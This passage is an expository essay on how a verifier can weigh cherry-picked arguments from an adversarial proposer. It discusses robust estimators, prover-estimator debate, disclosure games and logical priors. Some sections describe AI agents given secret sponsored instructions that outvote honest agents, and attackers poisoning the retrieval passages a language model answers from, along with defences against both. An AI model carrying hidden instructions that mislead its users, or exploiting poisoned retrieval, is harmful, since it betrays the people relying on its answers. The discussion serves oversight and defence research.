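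Huber proved in 1964 that his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance among rules that shift with the data, if c suits the contamination fraction (*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, 2024). The right c is about 1.14 for 10 per cent contamination and 1.345 for about 6 per cent. But the theorem assumes that the contamination is symmetric, and *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) points out that the set-up makes sense only on that assumption. A proposer who wants a high estimate will plant high values, which makes the contamination asymmetric, so the theorem does not show which rule is best against cherry-picking.

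Robust estimates lose more accuracy when the data are skewed, because their bias does not shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose repair costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most repairs are cheap and a few are expensive. The median is 0.69, and the mean after trimming 10 per cent from each end is 0.83. With more than about 35 genuine repair bills, the trimmed mean's bias is larger than the plain average's typical random error.

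Robustness throws away even more genuine evidence when that evidence consists of rare, large values. Suppose floods cost a town £1 million in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the other years, an average of £10,000 a year. An adversary who can alter 1 per cent of the records can make this town look like one that never floods, or the reverse. Any rule that allows for such an adversary must be wrong by at least £5,000 a year for one of the two towns. Diakonikolas and Kane use pairs of distributions like these, which differ only in their tails, to explain the error of order √ε × σ in the earlier guarantees.

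### One decisive consideration among a hundred

For a yes-or-no question, the verifier can measure each consideration in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. If considerations are independent, their log-odds add up. A consideration worth 10 units multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Suppose the verifier starts at even odds and receives 100 valid considerations. One is worth 10 units and the other 99 are neutral. Adding them up gives odds of 22,000 to 1, a probability of 99.995 per cent. If the verifier caps each consideration at 2 units, the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, and the probability is 88 per cent. If it takes the median, which is 0, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

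The cap allows for the chance that an argument that looks valid is wrong. Suppose one such argument in a hundred has a flaw that the verifier can't detect, and that flawed arguments look just as convincing when the claim is false. If the claim is false, the verifier will see a convincing argument about 1 per cent of the time, so the argument cannot be worth much more than 100 to 1, or 4.6 units. A cap of 2 units is right if about one such argument in seven is flawed.

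According to *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), the classical test between two hypotheses, which adds up log-odds without limit, is not robust, and Huber constructed the optimal robust test. His test caps how much each observation can contribute in either direction.

The best cap therefore depends on how often arguments of a given kind fail. A uniform cap of 2 units sets the same limit for a mathematical proof as for a rumour.

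Votes can discard decisive considerations in the same way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes a traveller who consults five AI agents, three of which have secret instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two notice that the hotel has too few rooms for the group, but lose the vote three to two.

No voting rule can fix this if it looks only at final answers and treats all agents and answers alike. To withstand two corrupted agents out of five, the rule must usually choose the answer that three agents give, so it will usually choose the corrupted agents' answer when there are three of them. The researchers instead let agents take turns adding short passages to one shared answer, so that a later agent can read "too few rooms" before the group commits to an answer. In their tests, this substantially improved accuracy when most agents were corrupted, and average accuracy was about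 the same as with voting when a minority were. Their theory requires two honest agents' corrections to outweigh the harm from three corrupted ones, so the result depends on the strength of the arguments as well as the number of agents.

The same failure has occurred in medical AI. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports a case in which several AI agents examined a scan to decide whether the brain's ventricles were enlarged. The minority had made the correct observation, but the system counted votes instead of looking at the image again.

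### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Some people would limit the influence of strong arguments even without an adversary. Holden Karnofsky defends this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He contrasts *sequence thinking*, which puts every belief into one model and accepts whatever the model implies, with *cluster thinking*, which considers a question from several perspectives and limits the weight of the uncertain ones. Under cluster thinking, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

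His main reason is that one bad number can ruin a long calculation. He cites an argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, that depends on ten propositions with probabilities of 50 to 80 per cent. At 65 per cent each, the product is about 1.3 per cent. If one of the ten should have been 1 in 100,000, the right figure is about 2 in 10 million. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models without letting any one dominate. If one component differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, a programmer would suspect a coding error.

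Karnofsky limits an argument's weight according to how uncertain it is, however large its conclusion. He says sequence thinking and cluster thinking agree when a calculation is reliable enough, so a consideration worth 22,000 to 1 could keep its full weight if it had survived enough scrutiny. He also values sequence thinking for finding new ideas, because it lets one extreme factor lead to a surprising conclusion.

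Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst, argues in *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind* that, for questions about human affairs, many weak and independent arguments usually predict better than one relatively strong argument. His example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises earnings, and his evidence includes the skills that well-paid jobs require, the subjects that wealthy people studied and what his friends believe. Six independent arguments worth only 2 to 1 each would together be worth 64 to 1. Each is worth about 0.7 units, so a cap of 2 does not affect them. Fifteen such arguments would outweigh the single consideration worth 22,000 to 1.

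One objection to capping the weight of each argument is that a few arguments often provide most of the evidence. Suppose twenty arguments are worth 20 units in total. If each is worth 1 unit, a cap of 2 units per argument removes nothing. If four are worth 4 units each and the other sixteen share the remaining 4 units, the cap removes 8 of the 20 units.

Arguments for the same conclusion also often share a source, as when the economists all relied on one faulty survey. If Sinick's six arguments did, they might together be worth 2 to 1 instead of 64 to 1, and capping each one separately would not correct the overcounting.

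*TriShieldRAG* (2026) measured an extreme case. Language models from three companies answered questions using the same texts, all of which an attacker had poisoned. The models' agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99 per cent of the time.

Weak arguments are also easy to produce, which helps a proposer. A verifier surrounded by people on one side of a dispute will hear many weak arguments for that side and few for the other. Comparing the strongest argument on each side reduces this bias, and Sinick concedes that people who rely on one strong argument are generally better at recognising selection effects. His advice is therefore better suited to a verifier that gathers its own arguments than to one that receives them from a proposer.

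### Exempting proofs

The trade-off applies only when the verifier cannot tell genuine considerations from hostile ones. Checked proofs are an exception, so the verifier could exempt them from the cap. The fact that one of any two consecutive integers is even would then have its full effect.

A blanket exemption for proofs brings back the original problem, because cherry-picked considerations can also be valid proofs. In the sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.01, each consideration proves the value of one term, so a proposer who shows only the positive terms can again push the estimate to about +50.

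The narrower exemption mentioned earlier is safe because it uses proofs only to move an impossible estimate to the nearest possible value. The truth lies within the proven range, so this move always brings the estimate closer to the truth, whichever proofs the proposer chose to show.

This rule withstands the earlier attacks. A proof that A = 1 shows only that A + B + C lies between −1 and 3, so an estimate of 0 does not change. Proofs of 5,000 positive terms also leave an estimate of 0 unchanged, because the other 5,000 could subtract up to 50, bringing the sum of all 10,000 as low as 0.

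However, the rule also ignores honest partial evidence. Suppose an honest party proves the values of 9,000 randomly chosen terms, which add up to 0.9. The other 1,000 terms could raise or lower the total by up to 10, so the proven range runs from −9.1 to 10.9 and the estimate remains 0. Adding up the known terms would have given 0.9, with a typical error of about 0.3, compared with about 1 for an estimate made without looking at any terms.

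### Prover-estimator debate

Most arguments mix steps that a computer could check with steps that need judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, suggest requiring formal proofs for the mathematical steps and using a new kind of debate for the rest. They want to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

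In older protocols, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and makes a separate subclaim for each interval that it contains no factor. A fast test can show both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater does not know which subclaim to attack.

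The new protocol gives the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, only has to give probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
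4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities fixes which subclaims count as true, and this implies an answer to the question. Alice gains or loses points according to the gap between that answer and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim and Bob's last probability is compared with that judgement.

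Alice also gets a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so Bob loses more from a contradiction exposed late than he gained from his earlier misstatements.

The number ρ measures how delicate an argument is. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities in this definition, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrected this by using each subclaim's marginal probability of error.

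Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. To overturn this conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong. If Bob picks that quarter at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead depends on a chain of 20 steps that must all be true, one wrong step overturns it. If Bob picks the wrong step at random, each step is wrong with probability 1/20 and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 20.

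A correct chain can lose. Suppose the protocol uses ρ = 4 with one level of subclaims, and Alice is right. If Bob is honest, she receives only the opening reward of 1/4², or about 0.06. But Bob could instead give her answer a probability of 0 and claim that exactly one of her 20 steps is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His claims are consistent, and they give each step a 95 per cent probability of being true. Alice can challenge only one step. The judge confirms that it is true, and she receives 0.05 for Bob's small error, so Bob does better by rejecting her correct argument than by accepting it.

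The same tactic fails against the argument about the drug. Bob would have to give each supporting study a probability of 75 per cent, and Alice would receive 0.25 for challenging one of them.

The protocol rejects the correct chain because it looks exactly like a dishonest one. If one of the 20 steps were false and nobody could find it, it would be sensible to give each a 95 per cent probability of being true.

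Dishonest arguments lose whether or not they are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, so she can rarely gain by challenging them. If she answers correctly only 60 per cent of the time, her average payoff is at most 60 per cent of what an honest Alice can secure, plus a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims at each level, a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and 10¹⁸ for twenty.

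Stability does not limit the influence of a single consideration as a median does. If a conclusion depends on only one subclaim, it is wrong only when that subclaim is wrong, so ρ is 1. Alice can therefore win with a single decisive consideration that a median would ignore, as long as she can defend it at the levels below. Long chains of argument, like the ten-step calculation that worried Karnofsky, do worse.

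Raising ρ admits more delicate arguments but weakens the incentives. A useful training signal needs about ρ^d debates, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, this is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 3.2 million for ρ = 20.

### Losses in question-answering systems

Researchers have measured the losses caused by robustness in systems that find relevant texts for a language model to use when answering a question. An attacker can plant false texts among the search results. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately, then builds the final answer from keywords that recur across those answers. A single planted passage can therefore affect only one of the separate answers.

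*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested RobustRAG with ten passages per question. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests with other models and attacks. The table gives some of the results as scores out of 100. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the share of questions an attacker would have to target before RobustRAG improved the average score.

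| Task and model | Source | No attack: undefended → RobustRAG | Attack: undefended → RobustRAG | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, GPT-4o-mini | Shen and colleagues | 66.6 → 60.4 | 41 → 59.4 | 25% |
| Writing biographies, GPT-4o-mini | Shen and colleagues | 81 → 61.2 | 9.8 → 61.4 | 28% |
| Questions needing several passages, Mistral-7B | Quan and colleagues | 73 → 57 | 38 → 57 | 46% |
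| Questions needing several passages, Llama-3.1-8B | Quan and colleagues | 76 → 55 | 43 → 64 | 50% |
| Short factual questions, Vicuna-7B | Tan and colleagues | 67 → 48 | 31 → 40 | 68% |
| Short factual questions, Mistral-7B | Tan and colleagues | 61 → 67 | 26 → 66 | none needed |

Without an attack, the losses are largest on questions that require combining information from several passages. Across three models, Quan and colleagues found losses of 16 to 21 points on these questions, compared with 6 to 11 on short factual ones. On a third set of questions, the change ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 7. This fits the distinction between passages that are noisy readings of the whole answer and passages that are components of it. The model can read noisy readings separately and compare the results, but reading components separately breaks the answer up before the system combines anything.

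Shen and colleagues avoid most of the loss by reading passages separately only to choose which ones to keep. Their system answers the question from each passage, checks which answers contradict each other and finds the largest group without contradictions. It breaks ties in favour of passages that the search engine ranked higher. The model then reads the chosen passages together. Without an attack, the system scored 66 on the short questions and 80.1 on the biographies, within a point of the undefended system. With the last passage attacked, it scored 65.4 and 79. It would still leave out a lone correct passage that contradicts several wrong ones, as in the hotel example.

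Choosing passages can also hurt performance. Quan and colleagues' system represents each passage's effect on a model as a point in many dimensions, measures how far each point is from the geometric median and keeps at most half of the passages. Attacks rarely succeeded against it, but even without an attack, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7 points on the short factual questions and 15 on those needing several passages.

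These experiments used small or old models. Quan and colleagues also used only 100 questions from each data set, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

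## Would it be better to reason about how the arguments were chosen?

A robust estimator uses only the content of the considerations. A verifier could also learn from the proposer's choice to show these considerations and not others. Christiano and colleagues wanted a verifier's beliefs to take this choice into account, and economists have worked out what that can achieve when the verifier knows what the proposer wants.

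### The clever arguer

In the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must not lie, but he may leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If you can't inspect the box and you update on each sign in the ordinary way, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make you believe almost anything.

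Yudkowsky's answer is to update on the event that the arguer mentioned the stamp, and not merely on the stamp. If θ is the truth and m is the set of considerations shown, the rule is

P(θ | proposer shows m) ∝ P(θ) × P(proposer shows m | θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor depends on how the proposer chooses.

In one of his examples, a coin comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on the speaker's rule:

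- If the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported any result, it is 89 per cent.
- If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is 59 per cent.
- If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6 per cent.

Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to think a critic is hiding more of them. The blue stamp is still evidence, and the correction for selection applies mainly when a person hears one side of an unfamiliar question.

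### Scepticism that forces full disclosure

If the proposer expects the verifier to reason this way, it may gain nothing by hiding anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. The seller can say nothing or make a true statement such as "at least six", but cannot lie.

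A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six apples, because a seller with more would have said so. For the same reason, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, the seller does best to state the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with N pieces of data. The salesman can always report everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would:

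expected quality given the report ≥ expected quality given all the data

Averaged over all the data the salesman might have, both sides equal the quality the buyer expected at the start. One side can't be higher in some cases unless it is lower in others, so they are always equal and the report hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

Full disclosure works even if the proposer supplies every consideration, whereas robust estimators offer no protection in that case. It also works for components, such as the terms in the earlier sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.01. Suppose the proposer knows every term and shows only the 5,000 positive ones. A sceptical verifier counts each hidden term as −0.01 and gets the correct total, 50 − 50 = 0.

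The argument needs several assumptions:

- The proposer cannot lie, and the verifier can check its claims at no cost.
- Showing a consideration costs nothing, and the verifier can take in as many as the proposer has.
- The verifier can tell when the proposer is holding something back.
- The verifier knows in which direction the proposer wants to move the estimate.
- The verifier draws the sceptical conclusion, and the proposer expects this.

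The third is especially doubtful for arguments. Suppose the proposer has calculated only 6,000 of the 10,000 terms and shows the 3,000 positive ones. A verifier who assumes that the proposer knows every term counts each of the other 7,000 as −0.01 and estimates the sum at −40, when the true sum is near 0. The proposer cannot correct this by showing its negative terms, because the verifier has already counted them as negative.

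Milgrom suggested treating N as a random number that the buyer cannot check, but did not explore the idea. Dye studied a simple case in 1985, which *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises. The seller has either one piece of evidence or none, and the buyer knows only the probability that the seller has it. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and the seller has counted them with probability one half. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 then stay silent, and buyers treat a silent seller's box as holding about 41. A seller who has counted ten apples therefore gets the price of 41. An honest seller who has not counted gets the same price, although such boxes hold 50 on average. If 90 per cent of sellers have counted, the threshold falls to about 24.

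Gao extends this to large data sets, where a proposer can drop results until the rest look like honest data from a better state of the world. Suppose 60 per cent of patients improve on an effective drug and 40 per cent on a useless one. A company whose useless drug helped 400 of 1,000 patients can drop 333 of the failures. The remaining 667 patients have a success rate of 60 per cent, like 667 patients in an honest trial of an effective drug. Buyers who know that companies do this will be sceptical of all of them, which hurts honest companies with small trials and helps companies with large trials and bad results. As the verifier's uncertainty about how much data the proposer has shrinks to zero, proposers go back to disclosing everything.

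That uncertainty may be hard to remove. In the model of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the proposer can run additional experiments and reveal only some of the outcomes, and the verifier cannot see how many it ran.

### The best three of a hundred

The verifier may also have too little time to hear every argument. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman can then do no better than to show the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest one shown.

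Suppose a proposer has 100 noisy readings of a quantity whose true value is 0, with errors that follow a standard normal distribution. It shows a verifier the highest three, which average about 2.2. A verifier who knows that these are the highest three of 100 subtracts 2.2 and gets about 0. A verifier who thinks the proposer had only ten readings subtracts about 1.1, the expected average of the highest three of ten, and gets an estimate that is about 1.1 too high.

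| Readings the verifier thinks the proposer had | Correction | Estimate (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 | −2.5 |

The correction also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors have the same standard deviation but follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the best three of 100 average about 2.6. The estimate of a verifier that assumes a normal distribution will be 0.4 too high, even if the verifier knows N exactly.

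If the verifier has both facts right, selection can even help it. The average of the best three of 100 normal readings varies by only about 0.3, compared with 0.58 for three random readings. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that the highest readings from a larger pool of known size are more informative than the same number of random ones when errors are normal. They are less informative when errors are exponential.

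A robust estimator still requires most of the readings to be honest, so suppose the verifier also has 30 honest readings of its own. The proposer's three then make up 9 per cent of the readings and move the median by only about 0.13, whether the proposer picked them from ten readings or a million. The honest readings add a random error of about 0.23.

The verifier can also safely overestimate ε, because doing so weakens its guarantee but doesn't change the median. An upper limit on N is less useful. If the verifier knows only that the proposer had at most 1,000 readings, the true value could, ignoring chance, be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.2.

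### Do people make the correction?

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 414 students, who played as senders or receivers. Each round used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow and held balls lettered A to D. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were As, compared with 10 per cent in the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and N random balls, and could show the receiver up to K of those balls. Senders earned more if the receiver thought the urn was red, while receivers earned more for accurate guesses. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers.

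How strongly an A suggests that the urn is red depends heavily on N, the number of balls the sender drew. If K is 1 and the sender shows an A whenever there is one, the probability that the urn is red after an A is shown is 82 per cent when N is 1, 60 per cent when N is 10 and barely above 50 per cent when N is 50.

Most senders showed their best balls. A minority avoided showing high letters when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, and this made messages more informative than the theory predicts. Receivers became more sceptical as N rose, but their guesses were still too optimistic in every version of the game. They made these errors even though they knew N, the sender's motive and the contents of both urns, which someone hearing a real argument would rarely know.

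Farina and colleagues also point out that a rule requiring senders to show exactly K balls would achieve little when N is large. Senders with 10 or 50 balls already showed at least 95 per cent of the number allowed, so the distortion came from which balls they showed.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) uses a model of court cases to study when evidence is useful regardless of how well the parties reason. The conditions it gives fail if a litigant's private information is strong enough compared with what the evidence suggests at face value, and the evidence may then mislead the court.

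### How many kinds of proposer can a verifier allow for?

A verifier unsure of N can assign probabilities to several values. If it thinks 10 and 100 are equally likely, its estimate in the example will fall between 0 and 1.1. The three readings are only weak evidence of which value is right. The gap between the highest and third highest averages 0.88 for a pool of ten and 0.56 for a pool of 100, but it varies a lot.

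N is only one of the things that the verifier might have wrong, so a cautious verifier might want to allow for every method that a proposer could use. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, argued in 2020 that this is impossible for any reasoner that a computer could run. He makes four assumptions:

1. *Computability.* An algorithm can calculate the verifier's probabilities.
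2. *Honesty.* The verifier distinguishes "X" from "the proposer claims X", and is certain of X if the proposer claims it.
3. *Richness.* The verifier gives some probability to every computable method of choosing claims. One such method is to list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and nothing else.
4. *Consistency.* The verifier never gives both a statement and its negation a probability above 50 per cent.

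Suppose the proposer does list the theorems. Rival hypotheses keep making wrong predictions, so after finitely many claims the verifier can become more than 50 per cent confident that the proposer is using this method. It must then be equally confident that the proposer will eventually claim every theorem. Because the verifier believes the proposer is honest, it must give every theorem a probability above 50 per cent. To be consistent, it must also give every statement that the axioms refute a probability of 50 per cent or less.

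The verifier's probabilities would therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this, so the four assumptions contradict each other. A little doubt about the proposer's honesty does not remove the contradiction, because a verifier who is 90 per cent sure of the method and 90 per cent sure of each claim must still give every theorem a probability of at least 81 per cent.

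One can object that the contradiction has little to do with selection. Probability theory requires the verifier to believe every consequence of its hypotheses, including those nobody has had time to work out, and this would be a problem with any sufficiently complicated speaker. Demski largely accepts this objection and sees the result mainly as a limit on how much a verifier can learn about its source. In practice, the verifier has to consider a limited range of methods, such as "show the best k of N", and its correction may be wrong for a proposer who uses another method.

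### Misleading a verifier with the order of proofs

Ignoring selection altogether is dangerous too, even if the proposer proves every claim. Demski (2018), in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, recalls his earlier theorem about verifiers that update on each proved statement without asking why the proposer offered it. If such a verifier is computable, obeys the rules of propositional logic and gives no theorem a probability of zero, the proposer can push the verifier's belief in an unsettled statement as close to 0 or 1 as it likes, and back again, using only true statements.

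For example, let x be the twin prime conjecture and suppose the verifier gives it a probability of one half. Let t be the statement that the sixth decimal digit of √103 is odd. The digit is 1, so t is true, but the verifier has not calculated the digit and also gives t a probability of one half. The proposer proves "if x, then t", which follows trivially from t. The verifier had considered four combinations equally likely, and the proof rules out the one in which x is true and t is false. x is true in one of the three that remain, so its probability falls to one third.

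The digit has nothing to do with twin primes. If the proposer had proved t directly, the probability of x would have stayed at one half, and an honest party can still restore it by proving t. The verifier goes wrong because it does not account for why someone who could prove t would offer the roundabout statement instead.

The proposer never runs out of such statements. If every theorem had a probability above one half given x, the verifier's probabilities would again separate provable statements from refutable ones, which is impossible. So there is always a theorem t whose probability given x is at most one half, and proving "if x, then t" at least halves the odds on x. Ten such proofs reduce even odds to 1 to 1,024 or lower. Proofs of the form "if x is false, then t" push the odds back up. Demski had also shown that updating on "t is provable" instead of on t doesn't help.

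### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way to prevent this. His verifier starts with a fixed probability distribution μ over all the sentences of a formal language, and gives every sentence some positive probability. It imagines that a random process produces the statements it hears:

1. Draw a sentence at random from μ and put it on a list.
2. Draw another. If it contradicts the list by the rules of propositional logic, discard it and draw again. Otherwise, add it to the list.
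3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list. When the proposer proves its fifth statement, the verifier updates on the fact that this statement is fifth on the list, not merely on its being true. An algorithm can calculate the resulting probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time.

As long as x is unsettled, it could be the next sentence drawn, and the chance of this is at least μ(x). Its negation could also be next, with a chance of at least μ(not x). Therefore

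μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x)

whatever the proposer has shown and in whatever order. If μ(x) is 0.02 and μ(not x) is 0.01, the probability of x stays between 2 and 99 per cent until somebody settles the question.

The trick with the digit can still lower the probability of x, but not below the chance that x is drawn first. Once "if x, then t" is on the list, drawing "not t" would rule x out. Each further statement of this kind adds another sentence that would rule x out if drawn, but does not change the chance that x is drawn first.

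The probabilities also converge as the list grows, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose one such sentence has μ = 0.02 and belongs to a finite set of sentences with 99.9 per cent of the total probability. The chance of drawing it before any sentence outside the set is at least 0.02/0.021, or about 95 per cent, so sentences outside the set can have only a small effect. The sentences in the set have finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some finite time the proposer has ruled out every combination it ever will, and its later statements hardly matter. A larger set makes the remaining effect as small as one likes.

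Under Eisenstat's prior, the final probabilities depend on which sentences the proposer eventually states, but not on their order. The proposer therefore can't mislead by ordering proofs, but can still mislead to some extent by never stating certain theorems, since this can change the final probabilities.

### When the floor is tiny

The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. If μ roughly halves with each additional bit in a sentence's length, a 100-bit sentence gets about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. The proposer can then push the probability of x down to a floor of about 10⁻³⁰, the chance of 100 heads in a row, or up to a ceiling of about 1 − 10⁻³⁰. These limits are too weak to protect almost any decision.

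A verifier who knows its questions in advance can raise the floor by giving those questions most of the probability. Fifty yes-or-no questions have 100 possible answers, so each answer can have a probability of almost 1 per cent. The proposer might still be able to move the verifier's belief from 1 to 99 per cent. That is enough to change most decisions, but not those in which a 1 per cent risk is already too much.

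The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. The verifier's probabilities settle only after the proposer has ruled out all the combinations it is going to rule out, and the proposer decides when to do that. The probabilities can't keep making large swings forever, but they may still be in the middle of a long one when the verifier has to decide.

### What each remedy needs and what it guarantees

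| Remedy | What the verifier must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Robust estimator | An upper limit on the proposer's share, and that the honest considerations are well behaved | A bounded error, whatever the proposer does |
| Short list and trusted checks | A lower limit on the honest share, and a few trusted considerations | With enough checks, a candidate close to the truth, even if most considerations are hostile |
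| Sceptical listening | The proposer's aim, and whether it is holding anything back | Full disclosure, even if the proposer supplies everything |
| Correcting for the best k of N | The proposer's aim, N and the shape of the errors | An estimate that is right on average, but nothing if N is wrong |
| Eisenstat's prior | That every statement is true | A floor and a ceiling for unsettled statements, and eventual convergence |

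Which of these methods a verifier can use depends largely on its circumstances. A court knows what each lawyer wants, but honest arguments may not be in the majority, so it has more reason to consider how the arguments were selected. A robust estimator is better suited to someone who searches many independent sources and may know nothing about the motives of the few hostile ones.

A verifier with some honest readings can also use them to check its beliefs about the proposer. In the earlier example, the verifier's own 30 readings average about 0 and the proposer's three average 2.2. If the verifier knows that the errors are normal and that the proposer shows its best readings, it can estimate from this gap that the proposer chose from roughly 45 to 250 readings. Knowing this adds little to the verifier's estimate of the current quantity, because it inferred the pool size from its own readings.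 But it could use the pool size to make a reasonable correction on other questions where it hears only from the same proposer, if the proposer has about as many readings to choose from.
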